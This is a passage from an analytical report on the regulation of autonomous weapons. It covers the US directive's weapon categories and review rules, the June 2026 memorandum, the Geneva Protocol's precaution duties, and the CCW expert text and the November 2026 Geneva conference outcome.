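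The line is less clear when a group breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search could cover about 300 square kilometres. Searching an area that size looks much more like hunting a type of target than attacking a particular formation.

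Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or request more input. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected operating environment requires a new review. Drones like those in Ukraine could therefore need repeated reviews, because their developers keep retraining the recognition software.

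Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they fire at "materiel", meaning equipment, presumably including a jet with people inside. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

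The table applies these rules to weapons of the kinds described earlier, as if the US military were developing each of them now.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can only follow a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx with a veto | Operator-supervised | No, because it defends a crewed ship |
| Sentry gun that can fire at people without approval | Autonomous, even if it also has an approval mode | Yes, because people are not materiel |
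| Harpy | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |

A landmine arguably fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive explicitly excludes mines, along with unguided munitions, cyber weapons and unarmed robots. It therefore doesn't cover the oldest kind of American weapon that selects its own victims. Other rules cover mines, including a protocol to the convention under which the Geneva talks take place.

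### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can't mean that a person must approve every shot, because then no autonomous weapon could comply and the senior officials would have nothing to approve. The Phalanx, which can fire without approval, would also violate the requirement, but the directive exempts it from the review.

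The officials look for judgement in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander could exercise it by choosing the area, time limit and type of target, then launching the weapon and leaving the rest to software. The requirement also concerns what the design allows. A separate clause covers whether a particular commander uses good judgement, under which people must use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

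The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. This weakens the autonomous weapons clause in OpenAI's contract, because the clause depends largely on that policy.

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a single rule would be too strict for a Phalanx or too lax for a border sentry gun. But two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same weapon and both cite the directive. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by publishing the reasons for its approvals, with secret details removed, so that others could see what it has treated as appropriate.

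### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that it replaced an earlier policy, National Security Memorandum-25. The new memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 to reflect AI's growing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

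The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive's categories, but did not change them itself. The update was still pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since reissued the directive. A new text could change any of the category boundaries in the 2023 version.

AP quotes the memorandum as calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Even a weapon that searches for nine hours and chooses its own target meets this demand if the right officer ordered the launch.

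The Pentagon's doctrine on targeting, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at, gives a better idea of what it expects. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April without announcing the change. A new chapter on the future, described in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, predicts a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For weapons, this would mean that people go from approving actions to being able to veto them. The chapter adds that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

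A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This could be true of newer AI products, but not of all American weapons software, since the Phalanx and the Patriot select targets in automatic mode. The doctrine is about the future, so it does not contradict the official's statement about current practice.

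On the day of that report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support commanders in battle. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall in the directive's categories, which were written for weapons. An agent that ranks targets for an officer has no warhead, so its developers could argue that it needs no senior review, even if the officer accepts nearly all of its recommendations. An updated directive could close this gap by requiring review of the whole chain from sensor to weapon.

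The directive is an internal order, so a later administration can rewrite it, as the current one was told to do. Congress could make a limit more durable by putting it into law, for instance through the annual defence bill.

### What the law already asks of an attacker

The convention's members disagree about new rules, but they accept that existing humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the law's main requirements: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

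Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not launch the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

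An officer can carry out most of these duties when she activates the weapon. Even if she cannot verify which radar a Harpy will hit, she can examine the search area, make it smaller or use another weapon. The duty to avoid excessive harm requires her to estimate the danger to civilians across the whole area for as long as the weapon will be searching.

The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, its crew can't see the target, so nothing more can become apparent to them. On one reading, the crew break no rule, just as gunners break none when they fail to recall a shell. On a stricter reading, the commander should have foreseen the lost link, and failed to take proper precautions by choosing a weapon that nobody could stop if a better one was available. The protocol does not mention autonomous weapons, so it does not settle which reading applies to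 a drone that will search for several hours.

Article 36 of the protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The check comes early enough to change a target profile or threshold, but the state that wants the weapon does the check itself and need not publish the result.

The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Türkiye is not a party. Many lawyers regard the protocol's main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty, but states still disagree about the details.

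### The experts' text, clause by clause

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met for 30 days to draft the elements of a possible new agreement.

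The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons whose target parameters were set by a person, such as the Harpy. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the measures it lists apply to different parts of the sense-think-act loop.

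| Measure in the December draft | What it governs |
|---|---|
| Test the weapon, review its legality and reduce bias in its data | Development, including the target profile |
| Limit the types of target, and attack only military objects | The target profile |
| Limit the duration, area and number of engagements | Activation |
| Do not use the weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Activation |
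| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters by itself | The software's choices while the loop runs |
| Allow timely deactivation, or build in self-destruction or self-deactivation | The time between activation and the shot |

None of these measures requires a person to select the particular target or approve the shot. The closest one requires a human to assess the attacker's legal obligations, especially the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, but a commander could do that before launch. The measure on deactivation does not even guarantee that a person can veto an attack, because a weapon that no one can stop could satisfy it by destroying itself after nine hours.

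The draft is therefore much closer to the limits before launch that Boulanin and colleagues describe than to Sharkey's demand for a person at the moment of attack. It is also weaker than the table may suggest, because apart from a firm ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit, it mostly lists measures that states "should" take.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, made by speech recognition, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. The American directive, by contrast, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Just Security reports that operators of Anduril's Altius drone approve each attack, although the drone could carry out the whole mission alone. On the chair's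 explanation, the Geneva definition could cover the drone even if no operator ever used that capability.

The two definitions have also come closer in another respect. The chair said that a "specific group of targets" means a group chosen by the people planning the attack, such as a particular formation. A weapon that itself chooses targets within a class is covered by the definition. The directive makes almost the same distinction, and presumably leaves the same doubt about whether a formation that has scattered still counts as a specific group.

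Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version still requires human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The experts removed references to design and development, the stages at which engineers set the target profile and threshold. They cut a reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, leaving out human rights law. They also cut references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those four terms are not in the December draft, so they must have been added later, perhaps in the revised version of June 2026 that UNODA lists.

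The loss of "design and development" seems the most serious, because a commander who uses a weapon carefully can still be misled by a test that left out local farm trucks. But the final report still covers part of the subject. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair said the report includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and Türkiye's closing statement refers to a paragraph on legal reviews.

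### The conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a mandate to complete such negotiations within a year.

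The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, possibly that of a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding agreement was still open, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

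Supporters of a binding treaty were in the majority, though their number depends on what is counted. In September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. News reports in November put support at about 100 states or more. A majority was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision.

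LB.ua, citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, but Ukraine relies heavily on drones that finish an attack without their pilots. A drone that can only follow a target its pilot has marked would be outside the Geneva definition, so Ukraine could accept the protocol and keep its most common type of guided drone. Ukraine might have more difficulty with drones that can also choose targets but have that function switched off.

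According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on the proposed timetable. Türkiye, whose state-owned company STM makes the Kargu, had told the experts that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It also said that control need not be constant or direct at every phase of a weapon's use, and that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Without these, an outside inspector would be unlikely to find out what a trained recogniser treats as a target.

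Britain and China avoided taking a clear side at the preparatory meeting in September. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support, and China wanted one acceptable to everyone.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia made the plainest case against new rules. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and he saw no convincing reason for more bans or restrictions. He accepted that human control is important but thought each state should decide what form it takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility in the text on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

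This position is stronger than campaigners sometimes allow. Attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon, and several bans in the December draft only repeat such rules. A state that ignores the existing law might well ignore a protocol too. General rules also cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, whereas a treaty based on today's drones could soon be out of date.

The claim that autonomous weapons will reduce harm is much less well supported. Better guidance may reduce stray explosions, as it seems to in Ukraine, but that does not show that software selects targets better than people do.

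Supporters of a treaty accept that some law already exists. Austria's delegate argued that states need legal clarity because differing national interpretations could undermine the law they already share. For example, if one army reads the duty to cancel an attack as requiring a working link and another does not, both can say they obey the law while fielding very different weapons. Russia's proposal that each state choose its own form of control would make such differences permanent.

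The convention's history also counts against the view that general law is enough. Causing unnecessary suffering was already illegal when states agreed on the protocol against blinding lasers, but they still thought it worth banning that weapon specifically. A limit on an autonomous weapon's search time or area could similarly turn a general duty of care into a number that a commander can follow and a court can check.

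In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) went further than the experts' text. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and software cannot detect that use from the building's shape. The rules would leave the Harpy's radar profile largely unaffected but would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at people by itself. This makes them easier to apply than a general requirement for judgement.

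Campaigners also argue that delay is harmful. Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn warned before the conference that autonomous weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any new law exists, much as Bode and Watts say happened with air defence. The UN human rights office fears that weapons that target people will reach armed groups and criminals. A treaty between states would not bind a criminal gang, though it could make the weapons harder to buy.

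The two-year mandate keeps the consensus rule, so the experts can recommend a binding protocol in 2028 only if Russia and the United States agree to it. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could be stricter because its opponents would have no veto, but it would bind only the states that joined. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined the mine ban.
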